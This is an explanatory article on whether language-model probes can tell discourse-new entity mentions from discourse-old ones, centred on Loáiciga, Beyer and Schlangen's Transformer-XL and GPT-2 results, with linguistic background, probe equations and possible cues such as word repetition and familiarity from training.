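# Do language models represent whether an entity is new or already mentioned? Probes that classify novelty but struggle to locate entities

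## When an entity counts as new or old in a text

A text introduces people, things and events and later refers back to them. Linguists call each of these a discourse entity, and they call the words that refer to one, usually a noun phrase or a pronoun, a mention. A mention is discourse-new if it is the first in the text to refer to its entity, and discourse-old if the text has mentioned the entity before. To test whether language models, the neural networks that predict and generate text, represent this distinction internally, researchers train small classifiers on the numbers that a model computes while processing a text.

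Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022) found in *New or Old?* that a classifier given a mention could tell whether the entity was new or old with a score as high as 0.89 out of 1. The score fell as low as 0.51 when a classifier also had to find the mentions in the text.

This seems odd, because anything that detects that an entity is new should also have detected the entity. Both scores come from old models, Transformer-XL and GPT-2, released in 2019, but the result is still puzzling. Explaining it requires a careful definition of "new", a term linguists had been debating for half a century.

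### Karttunen's device and Heim's file cards

In *Discourse Referents* (1969), Karttunen imagined a device that reads a text, stores its content and can later answer questions about it. The device would need a file with one record for each individual in the text, counting events as individuals, and would have to recognise when the text mentions a new individual so that it could open a record.

Proper names are fairly easy for the device, because a name that has not come up before introduces a new person. Definite noun phrases, such as those with "the", are harder, because the device must first determine whether the phrase refers to anyone and, if it does, match it to the right record. In "Bill is the best student", the phrase "the best student" is non-referring because it describes Bill and does not pick out another person. The "it" in "it is raining" is also non-referring.

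Karttunen, who was mainly interested in indefinite phrases, said that an indefinite phrase establishes a discourse referent just in case it justifies a later pronoun or definite phrase for the same thing. Later authors often call this a "discourse entity". For example, "Bill has a car" can be followed by "It is black", but "Bill doesn't have a car" cannot, because there is no car for "it" to refer to. The referent doesn't need to exist in the world, so "Bill saw a unicorn" can be followed by "The unicorn had a gold mane".

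Whether a phrase like "a car" or "a dime" introduces a new entity depends on the sentence around it, and negation is only one factor. After "John managed to find an apartment", a writer can go on to describe the apartment, but not after "John didn't manage to find an apartment". "Bill can make a kite" introduces no particular kite. Yet "Bill didn't realize that he had a dime" does introduce a dime despite the negation, because "realize" presupposes that what follows is true. In "Bill says he saw a lion on the street", the lion exists only in Bill's account, and the writer can mention it again as long as the text is still reporting what Bill claims.

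Irene Heim turned the file into a theory of meaning in 1982. In Heim's metaphor, as Fraurud (1990) reports in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*, a listener starts a new card for each indefinite phrase, and for each definite one looks out a suitable old card and updates it. Beaver and Coppock, in *Novelty and Familiarity for Free*, restate the rule in a formal system. Each noun phrase carries a label *i*, which is just a number, and the context supplies a function *f* from labels to individuals. Write dom(*f*) for the set of labels that already have an individual attached. Then:

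- an indefinite phrase with label *i* requires that *i* ∉ dom(*f*), so the label is novel;
- a definite phrase with label *i* requires that *i* ∈ dom(*f*), so the label is familiar.

In "A glass broke last night. The glass had been very expensive," the first sentence attaches an individual to an unused label, say 7, and "the glass" in the second sentence uses 7 again. A sentence has no defined meaning in its context if an indefinite like "a glass" takes a label already in use, or a definite like "the glass" takes an unused one. Heim allowed a repair called accommodation, in which a listener who finds no card for a definite phrase adds the missing information to the file.

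Beaver and Coppock start from uniqueness, the requirement that at most one thing fits the description, and do not treat familiarity as part of what "the" means. They show that familiarity follows from uniqueness for ordinary phrases like "the glass", but not for phrases whose wording already guarantees uniqueness. Their evidence against familiarity as part of the meaning includes the sentence "Jane didn't score the only goal", which cannot be followed by "It wasn't a bicycle kick, either". If "the only goal" referred to a familiar entity, "it" should be able to refer to the same one.

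### New to the text and new to the reader

Ellen Prince argued in 1992 for separating two kinds of novelty that the discussion so far has treated as one. An entity can be new or old in the discourse, depending on whether it has already come up in the text, and new or old to the hearer, depending on whether the writer assumes that the audience knows of it. Birner, in *Discourse Functions at the Periphery*, illustrates the combinations with a 2003 Chicago Tribune sentence reporting that the governor of Illinois would endorse a construction budget.

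| | Hearer-old | Hearer-new |
|---|---|---|
| **Discourse-old** | "he", referring back to the governor later in the sentence | no cases expected |
| **Discourse-new** | "Gov. Rod Blagojevich", at first mention | "a $3.6 billion state construction budget" |

Prince left the cell for entities already mentioned but unknown to the audience empty, because a writer normally assumes that the audience is paying attention and so knows whatever the text has brought up. An entity the audience knows can still be new to the text. Tribune readers knew who their governor was, but the article had not yet mentioned him. This also applies to private acquaintances. Someone who says "I'm waiting for it to be noon so I can call Sandy Thompson" assumes that the listener knows Thompson, and would otherwise say something like "someone in California". Either way, the person to be called may well be discourse-new.

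Loáiciga and colleagues used only the discourse half of Prince's scheme. This makes the task cleaner, but familiarity from training can still be confused with an earlier mention in the text. A model trained on a lot of news may have seen a governor's name thousands of times before reading a text that mentions the governor for the first time.

### Why the form of a phrase does not settle its status

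If Heim's rule described actual texts well, a classifier could tell new entities from old ones just by checking for "a" or "the". Counts from real prose show how often this would work.

In *A Corpus-based Investigation of Definite Description Use* (1998), Poesio and Vieira classified all 1,040 phrases with "the" in 20 Wall Street Journal articles. Of these, 304 (29%) referred back to an entity that the article had introduced with the same noun, as when "the rig" follows "a rig". Another 503 (48%) had no link to anything earlier in the article, such as "the Iran-Iraq war", which needs no introduction. A further 193 (19%) depended on something earlier without repeating its noun, either because they renamed an entity already mentioned or because they named something the reader could infer. Between 29% and 48% of the phrases therefore referred to discourse-old entities, so treating every "the"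 as a sign of an old entity would be wrong at least half the time.

Fraurud had found much the same in eleven Swedish texts. Of 745 phrases with a definite noun, 61% were first mentions and 36% were later ones, so a definite phrase is poor evidence that an entity has already been mentioned. Because first-mention definites are the majority, Fraurud objected to treating them as exceptions that a listener has to repair. The other half of Heim's rule is more reliable, and an indefinite phrase is good evidence that an entity is new. Only 101 of 1,224 indefinite phrases (8%) referred to something already mentioned, even though Fraurud counted anything that could possibly pass as the same referent.

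Inferable entities are hard to classify as new or old. After "I am reading a book about Italian history", a writer can go straight on to "the author", whom the text has not mentioned but the reader could expect. Birner found that English word order treats such information inconsistently. Writers can move it to the front of a sentence, a position otherwise reserved for discourse-old material, but they can also postpone it in constructions that require hearer-new material. That would make it both discourse-old and hearer-new, the cell that Prince left empty. Birner resolves this by widening "discourse-old" to cover anything with a salient inferential link to the preceding text, which would make "the author" old, even though it is new if "old" means mentioned before.

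A third option is to give such mentions a class of their own. Markert, Hou and Strube (2012), in *Collective Classification for Fine-grained Information Status*, sorted 10,980 mentions from 50 Wall Street Journal texts into old (3,237), new (4,035) and mediated (3,708). A mediated mention refers to an entity that the text has not mentioned before, but that a reader can interpret only through another mention or general knowledge. The largest group, 1,592 mentions, consists of phrases grammatically linked to a known entity, such as "their liquor store". Another 924 depend on world knowledge, including names like "Poland", which correspond to Prince's hearer-old entities. In 663 bridging cases, the reader has to infer the link to something mentioned earlier, as with "the streets" in a passage about the town of Oranjemund. Another 253 are comparisons, like "others" after the name of one earthquake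 survivor. The rest are coordinated phrases with at least one old or mediated part (211) and values of a function mentioned earlier (65).

So about a third of the mentions in these news texts are neither plainly old nor plainly new, and a two-way scheme based on earlier mention labels them all new. This loses detail, but people agree more about whether a text has mentioned something than about how a reader would have worked it out. Poesio and Vieira measured agreement between human annotators with the kappa statistic, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa was 0.63 with their finer schemes and 0.76 when the only classes were first mention and subsequent mention. In the annotation by Markert and colleagues, too, the bridging cases were among the least reliable, with kappa between 0.61 and 0.71 depending on the pair of annotators.

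### The ARRAU corpus and a plant gene

Loáiciga and colleagues took their labels from ARRAU, a corpus of English texts described by Uryupina and colleagues in 2020. Human annotators marked which mentions in the corpus refer to the same entity. They decided whether each mention was new or old before looking for its antecedent. Mentions marked this way by humans are called gold mentions.

ARRAU covers all noun phrases, including those that refer to singletons, entities mentioned only once. In Fraurud's Swedish sample, 1,879 of the 2,209 first mentions (85%) had no later mention, so an annotation that skipped singletons would have lost most of the discourse-new class. ARRAU gives no status to non-referring phrases, since they introduce no entity, and Loáiciga and colleagues left them out of the set of mentions. They also left out the spoken dialogues and the narratives, which they presumed to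 be unlike the text their model was trained on.

One example in the paper comes from an article about researchers who "have isolated a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen". The next sentence adds that "The gene thus can prevent a plant from fertilizing itself". The passage, including its opening words about the researchers, contains eight mentions. Each mention has a span, which runs from its first word to its last, and a head, which is its central word.

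| Span | Head | Status | Nested in another mention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | researchers | old | no |
| they | they | old | no |
| a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen | gene | new | no |
| the production of pollen | production | new | yes |
| pollen | pollen | new | yes, twice over |
| The gene | gene | old | no |
| a plant | plant | new | no |
| itself | itself | old | no |

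The researchers are old because the excerpt starts partway through the article, which presumably introduced them earlier. "The production of pollen" is new even though it has a definite article. "A plant" is also new. The word "plant" appeared earlier in "a plant gene", but there it only describes the kind of gene and doesn't refer to a plant.

Because mentions can be nested, Loáiciga and colleagues prepared the data in two versions. The version with heads keeps all eight mentions. The version with spans keeps only the outermost ones, which leaves six, because the production and the pollen are inside the gene's span. Across the whole dataset, this reduces the number of mentions from 60,426 to 33,003, with about six in ten discourse-new in either version. If a later sentence of the article mentioned the pollen again, that mention would stay in the data as old, even though the first mention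 had been removed.

### Hidden states, probes and F1

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. Loáiciga and colleagues used the last layer of Transformer-XL, where the list has 1,024 numbers. Transformer-XL and GPT-2 are both causal language models, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. For the token *x* at position *t*, and leaving the layer aside,

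*h*ₜ = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ),

where *F* stands for everything the model computes. Nothing to the right of position *t* enters into it.

A probe is a small model that researchers train on these vectors to predict some property, while the language model stays frozen. *New or Old?* uses two kinds. A classification probe receives a gold mention and classifies it as new or old. A labelling probe labels every token, so it must also find the mentions, a task known as localisation. Loáiciga and colleagues reason that if a probe succeeds, its input must have contained the information the task requires. That seems right, but it does not show that the language model uses the information when it predicts text. Failure is harder to interpret, because the vectors may lack the information or hold it in a form that the probe could not extract.

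The scores are F1 scores, which combine two proportions. Precision is the share of a probe's predictions that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a crude rule labels pronouns and phrases with "the" as old, and everything else as new. In the plant gene passage, four of the eight mentions are new. The rule correctly labels three of them (the gene at its first mention, the pollen and the plant) but misses the production of pollen because that phrase contains "the". It labels no old mention as new, so precision is 3/3 = 1. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 for the new class is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

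The rule was given the mentions. If it had also needed to find their exact spans, marking "a plant gene" without the words that follow would have counted as both a false prediction and a missed mention, even with the right status. The 0.89 and the 0.51 also measure slightly different things, since the 0.89 is an F1 for discourse-new mentions alone and the 0.51 is an average over new and old mentions on whole spans.

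## How a classifier reads new or old from a mention's vectors

The score of 0.89 comes from the classification probe, which receives a gold mention and labels it new or old. Loáiciga and colleagues built two versions. One receives the hidden states of the mention and of everything before it in the document, while the other receives only those of the mention. The two versions score almost the same, and what this implies about language models depends a lot on the reason for the similarity.

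### From a document to one vector per mention

Loáiciga and colleagues ran each whole document through Transformer-XL, which processes long texts in segments and caches the hidden states of earlier ones. The vector for a token near the end of an article can therefore still reflect information from the beginning. They kept the last-layer vector for every token.

They then cut the document at each mention. The tokens before the mention form the context and the mention is the target, so each mention gives one example. For "The gene" in the plant gene passage, the context is everything from "The researchers" to "pollen", and the correct label is old. In the version of the data with heads, the target is just "gene", and "The" becomes the last word of the context. Because a mention that opens a document would have no context, they put a special marker token in front of it.

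Mentions vary in length, but the probe needs an input of fixed size. Loáiciga and colleagues got one by adding vectors together. If a mention occupies tokens *n*+1 to *m*, its vector is

*e* = *h*ₙ₊₁ + … + *h*ₘ.

A head is usually one word, so *e* is that word's vector. For the span "a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen", *e* is the sum of nine vectors. Because the vectors are summed rather than averaged, longer mentions will tend to have larger vectors, so *e* may also contain some information about length.

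### The equations with and without context

The version without context is about as simple as a classifier can be:

P(new | *e*) = σ(*w* · *e* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

Here *w* is a list of 1,024 weights, one for each number in *e*, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and *b*. The sigmoid function σ turns this total into the probability that the mention is new. A total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. The probe labels a mention new when the probability is above 0.5, which happens whenever the total is above zero.

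Because *e* is itself a sum, the total splits into one part per word:

*w* · *e* + *b* = *w* · *h*ₙ₊₁ + … + *w* · *h*ₘ + *b*.

So the probe just scores each word of the mention separately and adds up the scores. It has 1,025 adjustable numbers and cannot compare the mention with anything earlier in the text. If the scores depend on such a comparison, Transformer-XL must have made it while computing the vectors.

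The version with context adapts a classifier that Gupta and Durrett used in 2019 to follow the changing states of entities in descriptions of processes. Write *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ for the hidden states of the context tokens. The probe then takes five steps:

1. It scores each context token against the mention: *a*ᵢ = *c*ᵢᵀ *A* *e*.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1: αᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ).
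3. It uses the weights to average the context: *s* = Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ.
4. It combines the average with the mention: *g* = tanh(*C* [*s*, *e*]).
5. It computes a probability as before: P(new | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, *e*) = σ(*v* · *g* + *b*′).

The first step is called bilinear attention because the score is linear in each of two vectors, the context token's and the mention's. The probe learns *A*, a 1,024 × 1,024 table of weights that determines which kinds of context token count as relevant to which kinds of mention. If a context had three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the average *s* would consist mostly of the first token's vector. For "The gene", a well-trained probe might put most of the weight on the earlier "gene". In the fourth step, [*s*, *e*] is the two vectors placed end to end, *C* is another table of weights, and tanh maps each result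 to a value between −1 and 1.

This version has about 3,000 times as many weights as the version without context. *A* has more than a million, and *C* adds another two million if it produces a vector of the usual 1,024 numbers.

Loáiciga and colleagues trained both versions on 48,288 heads or 26,453 spans. They used the error on a separate development set of 3,382 heads or 1,855 spans to decide when to stop training. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics card. They ran everything with five random starting points and averaged the results.

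### What the probe scored

In the test data, 58% of the 8,756 heads and 60% of the 4,695 spans are new, so a probe could reach those accuracies by labeling every mention "new".

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens at once, so Loáiciga and colleagues tested it on a smaller dataset that excluded documents longer than 800 items, counted before GPT-2's tokenizer splits some words into pieces. They also reran Transformer-XL on this dataset. Each cell below gives the F1 for new mentions, the F1 for old mentions and the accuracy, the share of all mentions that the probe labelled correctly.

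| Input to the probe | Transformer-XL, all documents | Transformer-XL, shorter documents | GPT-2, shorter documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with context | 0.89 / 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Head alone | 0.89 / 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.85 / 0.88 |
| Span with context | 0.89 / 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Span alone | 0.88 / 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.80 / 0.84 |

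The two models give nearly the same results, even though only Transformer-XL has a special mechanism for long texts. The comparison uses only texts short enough for GPT-2, so it doesn't test whether that mechanism matters in longer ones.

The probe makes more mistakes on old mentions than on new ones. With Transformer-XL and heads alone, it correctly labelled 91% of the new mentions and 81% of the old ones. It mistook roughly 460 of the 5,084 new heads for old, and roughly 700 of the 3,672 old heads for new. Some bias towards "new" is to be expected, since 60% of the probe's training data are new mentions.

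### Why the preceding text adds so little

Adding the context did not improve accuracy for heads with either model, but it raised accuracy for spans by about two points, mostly on old mentions. With Transformer-XL, the probe correctly identified 81% of old spans with the context and 76% without it, a difference of about 94 spans out of 1,883.

Even those two points may not come from the context. The larger probe has the tanh step and about three million extra weights, which could help it make better use of *e* alone. Training the larger probe with the context blanked out would separate the two explanations, but Loáiciga and colleagues did not do this. The gap is also small compared with the variation between random starting points, which reached a standard deviation of 0.04 in some of their classification results. But it recurs with GPT-2, so it is probably real.

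The gain is probably small because the mention's vectors already contain what the probe could have taken from the context. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes step by step how attention carries information from earlier tokens into a token's vector in Pythia, a more recent family of causal models. Each token has its own vector, which every layer updates, and only attention can move information from one token's vector to another's. The model computes a "query" from the current token's vector and a "key" from the vector of every token up to and including it. The product of query and key determines how much the current token takes from each of the others.

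This is almost the same calculation as the first step of the larger probe. Write *r*ⱼ for the current token's vector and *r*ᵢ for an earlier one's. If the query is *Q* *r*ⱼ and the key is *K* *r*ᵢ, then, leaving aside the adjustments that models make for word order, their product is

(*K* *r*ᵢ)ᵀ (*Q* *r*ⱼ) = *r*ᵢᵀ (*K*ᵀ*Q*) *r*ⱼ.

With *A* in place of *K*ᵀ*Q*, this is the probe's score *c*ᵢᵀ *A* *e*. So the probe applies the same operation once more, after the language model has already applied it many times at every layer. Before Transformer-XL computes its last vector for "gene" in "The gene", it can match that word with the "gene" of the previous sentence many times and bring information forward. An extra round of attention would then add little information.

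The results with fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, fit this explanation, because adding the context raised accuracy by three to four points. This gain also shows that the larger probe can extract useful information from a context. The control is imperfect, because fixed vectors make matching easy. Both occurrences of "gene" have the same fastText vector but different Transformer-XL vectors, which may be harder to match with a single attention step.

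The comparison between heads and spans supports the same conclusion. A span like "The gene" includes the article, which is a useful clue, yet Transformer-XL did no better with whole spans than with heads. Loáiciga and colleagues infer that the head's vector already contains the necessary information, so the vector for "gene" would reflect the "The" in front of it. That seems plausible, although the head and span test sets contain different mentions, since only the heads include nested ones.

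*Slot Machines* (2026) found direct evidence that later tokens store information about earlier entities. In lists of characters and traits, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", probes could recover information about one character from the tokens of the next. But the models did not use this information for explicit retrieval, such as answering whether anyone on the list had a given trait. And the probes tested for information about an earlier entity, not for whether the current entity is new.

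A vector also does not contain everything that came before it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger causal model, while it processed texts about objects in seven boxes. The vectors did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes at once. But whether an entity is new is a single yes-or-no fact, so a vector could well encode it without a full record of the text.

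### Status still depends on context

Loáiciga and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode the distinction within the mention's own tokens, "regardless of the context". The smaller probe doesn't receive the context, but its input vectors come from a model that did. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that a mention's status can be determined without the preceding text, which is impossible by definition.

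If the article had begun with "The gene thus can prevent a plant from fertilizing itself", the same phrase, "The gene", would be the first mention, and its correct label would be new. Transformer-XL would also compute a different vector for "gene", because different tokens would precede it. If the probe's answer changed from old to new, the original vector would contain evidence of the earlier mention. If the answer stayed old, the probe would be relying on something in the phrase itself, such as the word "The".

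Loáiciga and colleagues did not remove earlier mentions in this way, so their results could be explained in two ways. Transformer-XL may have matched each mention against the preceding text and recorded the outcome, or it may have recorded what sort of phrase the mention is, and the probe learned that some sorts are usually old. In either case, adding the context would help little if the phrase is already a good enough guide to whether the mention is new or old.

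### What the probe does not have to do

Human annotators complete much of the task before the classification probe starts. They decide that "a plant gene that prevents the production of pollen" is one mention and that it ends at "pollen". For the version with heads, they also mark "gene" as the central word. Loáiciga and colleagues took these heads from ARRAU's manual annotation rather than computing them with a parser.

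The annotators have also decided which phrases refer to something, so the probe never has to classify a verb, a preposition or the "it" in "it is raining". Every phrase it sees is either new or old. A probe that runs on a whole text needs a third answer for tokens that belong to no mention.

Finally, the probe does not have to identify which entity an old mention refers to. Labeling "itself" as old counts as correct even if nothing in the vector connects "itself" with the plant. Karttunen's device would need that connection to find the right record. The score of 0.89 measures only how well the probe decides whether a phrase already known to refer to something needs a new record.

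### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

By the start of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated this probe on a current model or in a language other than English. The only figures for this design are still those for Transformer-XL and GPT-2, models that are now seven years old. It would be surprising if a current model's vectors did worse.

Work on newer models has mostly addressed related questions. *LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) tests whether models recognise novel and known entities, but it examines the models' behaviour rather than their hidden states. *ToMMeR* (2025) uses hidden states from newer models to locate mentions, but does not test whether those mentions are new or old.

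The most similar study is slightly older. In *What can Neural Referential Form Selectors Learn?*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2021) also trained a simple classifier to tell discourse-new mentions from discourse-old ones. They took their vectors from networks trained to choose whether a mention should be a name, a description or a pronoun. For this task, the researchers replaced every mention of an entity with the same tag. "The school" and "AWH Engineering College" both became "AWH_Engineering_College", so the classifier could not use the wording of the mention.

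The classifier still succeeded. With the networks that use attention, the average of its F1 scores for new and old ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Always answering "new" would have been correct for the 87% of mentions that were new, but would have scored only 0.47. So a neural network's vectors can contain information about discourse status even when the form of the phrase does not reveal it.

This doesn't settle the question for Transformer-XL, because the task was easier in other ways. With identical tags, the network only has to detect that a tag has occurred before, not work out that "the school" refers to the college. The texts were also very short, averaging 1.4 sentences. Chen and colleagues had trained the networks on a task that depends heavily on discourse status, whereas Transformer-XL only learned to predict the next word.

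A year later, the same group extended the work to longer texts and a second language in *Assessing Neural Referential Form Selectors on a Realistic Multilingual Dataset* (Chen, Same and van Deemter, 2022). They used the same probing tasks on networks trained on English and Chinese texts, in which 43% of the mentions were first mentions. The results suggested that choosing a form depends more on the surrounding discourse in Chinese, where writers can leave a pronoun out altogether, than in English. These networks were also trained to choose a form, so this study did not repeat the 2022 probe either.

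Loáiciga and colleagues noted that repeating the work in other languages would require texts in which humans had marked the status of each mention. That obstacle is now largely gone. Steuer, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interplay of Information Status and Information Content*, describe a corpus of literary prose with such labels in English and seven other languages: Chinese, Greek, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Turkish and Ukrainian. They used the labels to study how predictable new and old words are to a language model, but did not train probes on its hidden states. In their preliminary results, old pronouns were consistently more predictable than the average word, while common nouns were close to the average whether new or old.

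Steuer and colleagues point out a drawback of testing on famous novels. A model may already associate "Alice" with the heroine of *Through the Looking Glass* before the text introduces her, so familiarity from training could again be mistaken for an earlier mention. Testing in Chinese and Ukrainian is more promising because neither language has an equivalent of "the", so a probe that did as well in those languages could not be relying on the definite article.

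## Which cues the classifier may be using

The classification probe could reach an accuracy of 0.87 in several ways, some of which have little to do with tracking entities. Loáiciga and colleagues compared it with simpler classifiers, which give a rough idea of how well a classifier can judge novelty from the wording of a mention alone.

### What the baselines leave unexplained

One baseline labels every mention new. Another labels a mention old if it is a pronoun or starts with a definite article, and new otherwise. The rest are the same two probes, trained on fastText's fixed word vectors. The last two columns give recall for old mentions.

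| Classifier | Accuracy, heads | Accuracy, spans | Old heads found | Old spans found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "new" | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% |
| Pronoun and article rule | 0.65 | 0.71 | 40% | 57% |
| fastText, mention alone | 0.73 | 0.78 | 46% | 56% |
| fastText with context | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62% | 71% |
| Transformer-XL, mention alone | 0.87 | 0.85 | 81% | 76% |
| Transformer-XL with context | 0.87 | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |

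For heads, the fastText vector of a single word raises accuracy 15 points above always answering "new", and the Transformer-XL vector raises it another 14. Word form can therefore account for about half of the probe's gain on heads, and for 18 of the 25 points gained on spans.

Transformer-XL's 14-point lead over fastText on heads probably overstates what it gets from the earlier text, because its vector for a head can also reflect the preceding article. On spans, which include the article, the lead is only 7 points, or about 330 of the 4,695 test spans. The comparison is rough, partly because fastText vectors have 300 numbers and Transformer-XL's have 1,024.

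Nearly all of Transformer-XL's improvement over fastText is on old mentions. The fastText probe without context finds 93% of new heads, slightly more than the Transformer-XL probe's 91%. But it finds only 46% of old heads, while the Transformer-XL probe finds 81%. The question is therefore how Transformer-XL's vectors let the probe identify roughly 1,300 more old heads.

Loáiciga and colleagues argue that their probes are not "deterministically exploiting" the pronoun and article rule, because the probes' output differs from the rule's. They are right, but this difference only excludes a probe that uses the rule and nothing else. A probe could still give the article a lot of weight and combine it with other cues.

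Three other cues could account for the rest. The word may have occurred earlier in the text (repetition), the text may have already mentioned the same entity (identity), or the name may have appeared in the model's training data (familiarity). Of these, only identity makes an entity "discourse-old".

### Repeated words

The baselines do not include a rule that checks whether the head word has occurred before. Such a rule would be easy to run and might do well. Suppose it labels a mention old if the mention is a pronoun or if its head has already appeared in the document. In the plant gene passage, this rule gets "they", "itself" and the second "gene" right, along with the new gene, production and pollen. It also gets "researchers" right if the earlier part of the article used that word. Its only mistake is then "a plant", because "plant" has appeared in "a plant gene", so it gets seven of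 eight mentions right without representing entities. One passage proves little, but in ordinary prose, repeated words and repeated entities coincide often enough that a high score doesn't show which one the classifier is using.

The fastText probe with context could in principle detect repeated words. Adding context raised its recall for old heads from 46% to 62% but lowered its recall for new heads from 93% to 86%, as would be expected if it had started to treat some repeated words as old. But it detects repetition weakly because its attention spreads over the whole document. If one matching word among 1,000 scores 5 and the others score 0, the match gets only about 13% of the attention weight. So 0.76 probably understates how well a probe could do using repetition.

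Language models have better tools for detecting repeated words. Each layer has several attention heads (unrelated to the head of a mention), which are attention operations that run in parallel. Training can give one of these heads query and key weights that produce a high score whenever the two tokens being compared are the same word.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found attention heads that detect repeated tokens in the smallest version of GPT-2. They studied unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". At the second "John", two "duplicate token heads" attended mainly to the first. These heads also attended strongly to earlier occurrences in sequences of random tokens, so they don't need a meaningful sentence.

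Wang and colleagues tested what information these heads pass on by replacing their output, and that of two related heads, with output from other sentences. The prediction hardly changed when the other sentence had different names in the same positions, but it changed a lot when the position signal was different. The heads therefore seem to transmit where the earlier token was more than which name it was. The researchers did not confirm this in the weights, citing lack of time.

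The prediction also depends on repetition, which leads to mistakes. When the researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences.

Later work found similar mechanisms elsewhere. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes attention heads in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M that test whether a token has appeared before, without predicting what comes next. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces a "duplicate token" signal that one GPT-2 head adds to the hidden state when a name or other token recurs. A linear probe could read this kind of information. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the same signal marks a name to avoid in the Mary and John task but an item to copy in a task about coloured objects.

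Newer models also have such attention heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports heads in Gemma-2B that attend to an earlier identical token. *HeadMem* (2026) finds the same pattern in Qwen2.5 among the heads that retrieve information from a text. In Llama and Mistral, the corresponding heads mostly attend to the token after the match. This is the pattern of an induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made well known. After A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B is the next token.

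None of these studies covers Transformer-XL, but it probably also has some way to detect a repeated word, since it relies on attention too and its probing results are almost the same as GPT-2's.

### Related meanings and the same entity

A probe couldn't use repetition to recognise "the animal" as old after "a dog". It could use identity if the vector for "animal" reflected that the phrase refers to the dog. There is some evidence that hidden states contain information of this kind. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that information about named entities is concentrated in a small part of the vectors at early layers.

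But a model could also connect "animal" with "dog" just because their meanings are related. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention heads that copy individual tokens from "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a whole word. They disabled each group in models including Llama-2-7B by replacing the heads' output with its average. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still translate a list of words. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense strings.

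Feucht and colleagues did not test whether concept heads link two mentions of one entity, but their result makes it harder to interpret a probe that labels "the animal" as old. The probe might be detecting a match in meaning, which would be present even if the phrase referred to a different animal.

Some effects of earlier words do not extend to related words. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a word many times and then measured the probability that 13 models assigned to it in a new sentence. The probability rose and then fell as Wang added more copies. Words with similar meanings did not produce this pattern.

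### Names that are familiar from training

Language models contain signals for whether an entity is known from training, a counterpart to Prince's distinction between discourse-old and hearer-old. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked for these signals in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. One component was active on the last token of names like "Michael Jordan", and another on names like the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

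These components affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity component in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused to answer almost all of their questions. When they edited the model's weights so they could no longer write that component, the model refused much less often.

Anthropic researchers reported similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. The model normally declined to say which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, but it named a seemingly random sport when the researchers strengthened its features for known entities. However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

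A probe can easily detect whether a model is familiar with a name. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen famous name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 0.5. Simpler statistics of the models' activity also separated famous names from real but obscure ones, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

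Every name in Brzezinka's prompts occurs only once, so every entity is discourse-new and the signal can't come from an earlier mention. If the new-or-old probe used this signal, it might label a famous person old at first mention.

But familiarity probably explains little of the 0.87. In the news texts that Markert and colleagues annotated, only about 8% of mentions depended on world knowledge in this way, and all of those were first mentions, so a probe that treated familiar names as old would get them wrong.

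### A test with four continuations

Short invented texts, unlike most real ones, make it possible to separate repeating a word from referring to the same entity. For example, the opening sentence "A dog stopped at the gate" can be followed by one of four phrases, and the probe then classifies the head of that phrase.

| Continuation | Correct label | If the probe uses repetition | If it uses identity | If it uses only the article or "another" |
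|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog … | old | old | old | old |
| Another dog … | new | old | new | new |
| The animal … | old | new | old | old |
| A cat … | new | new | new | new |

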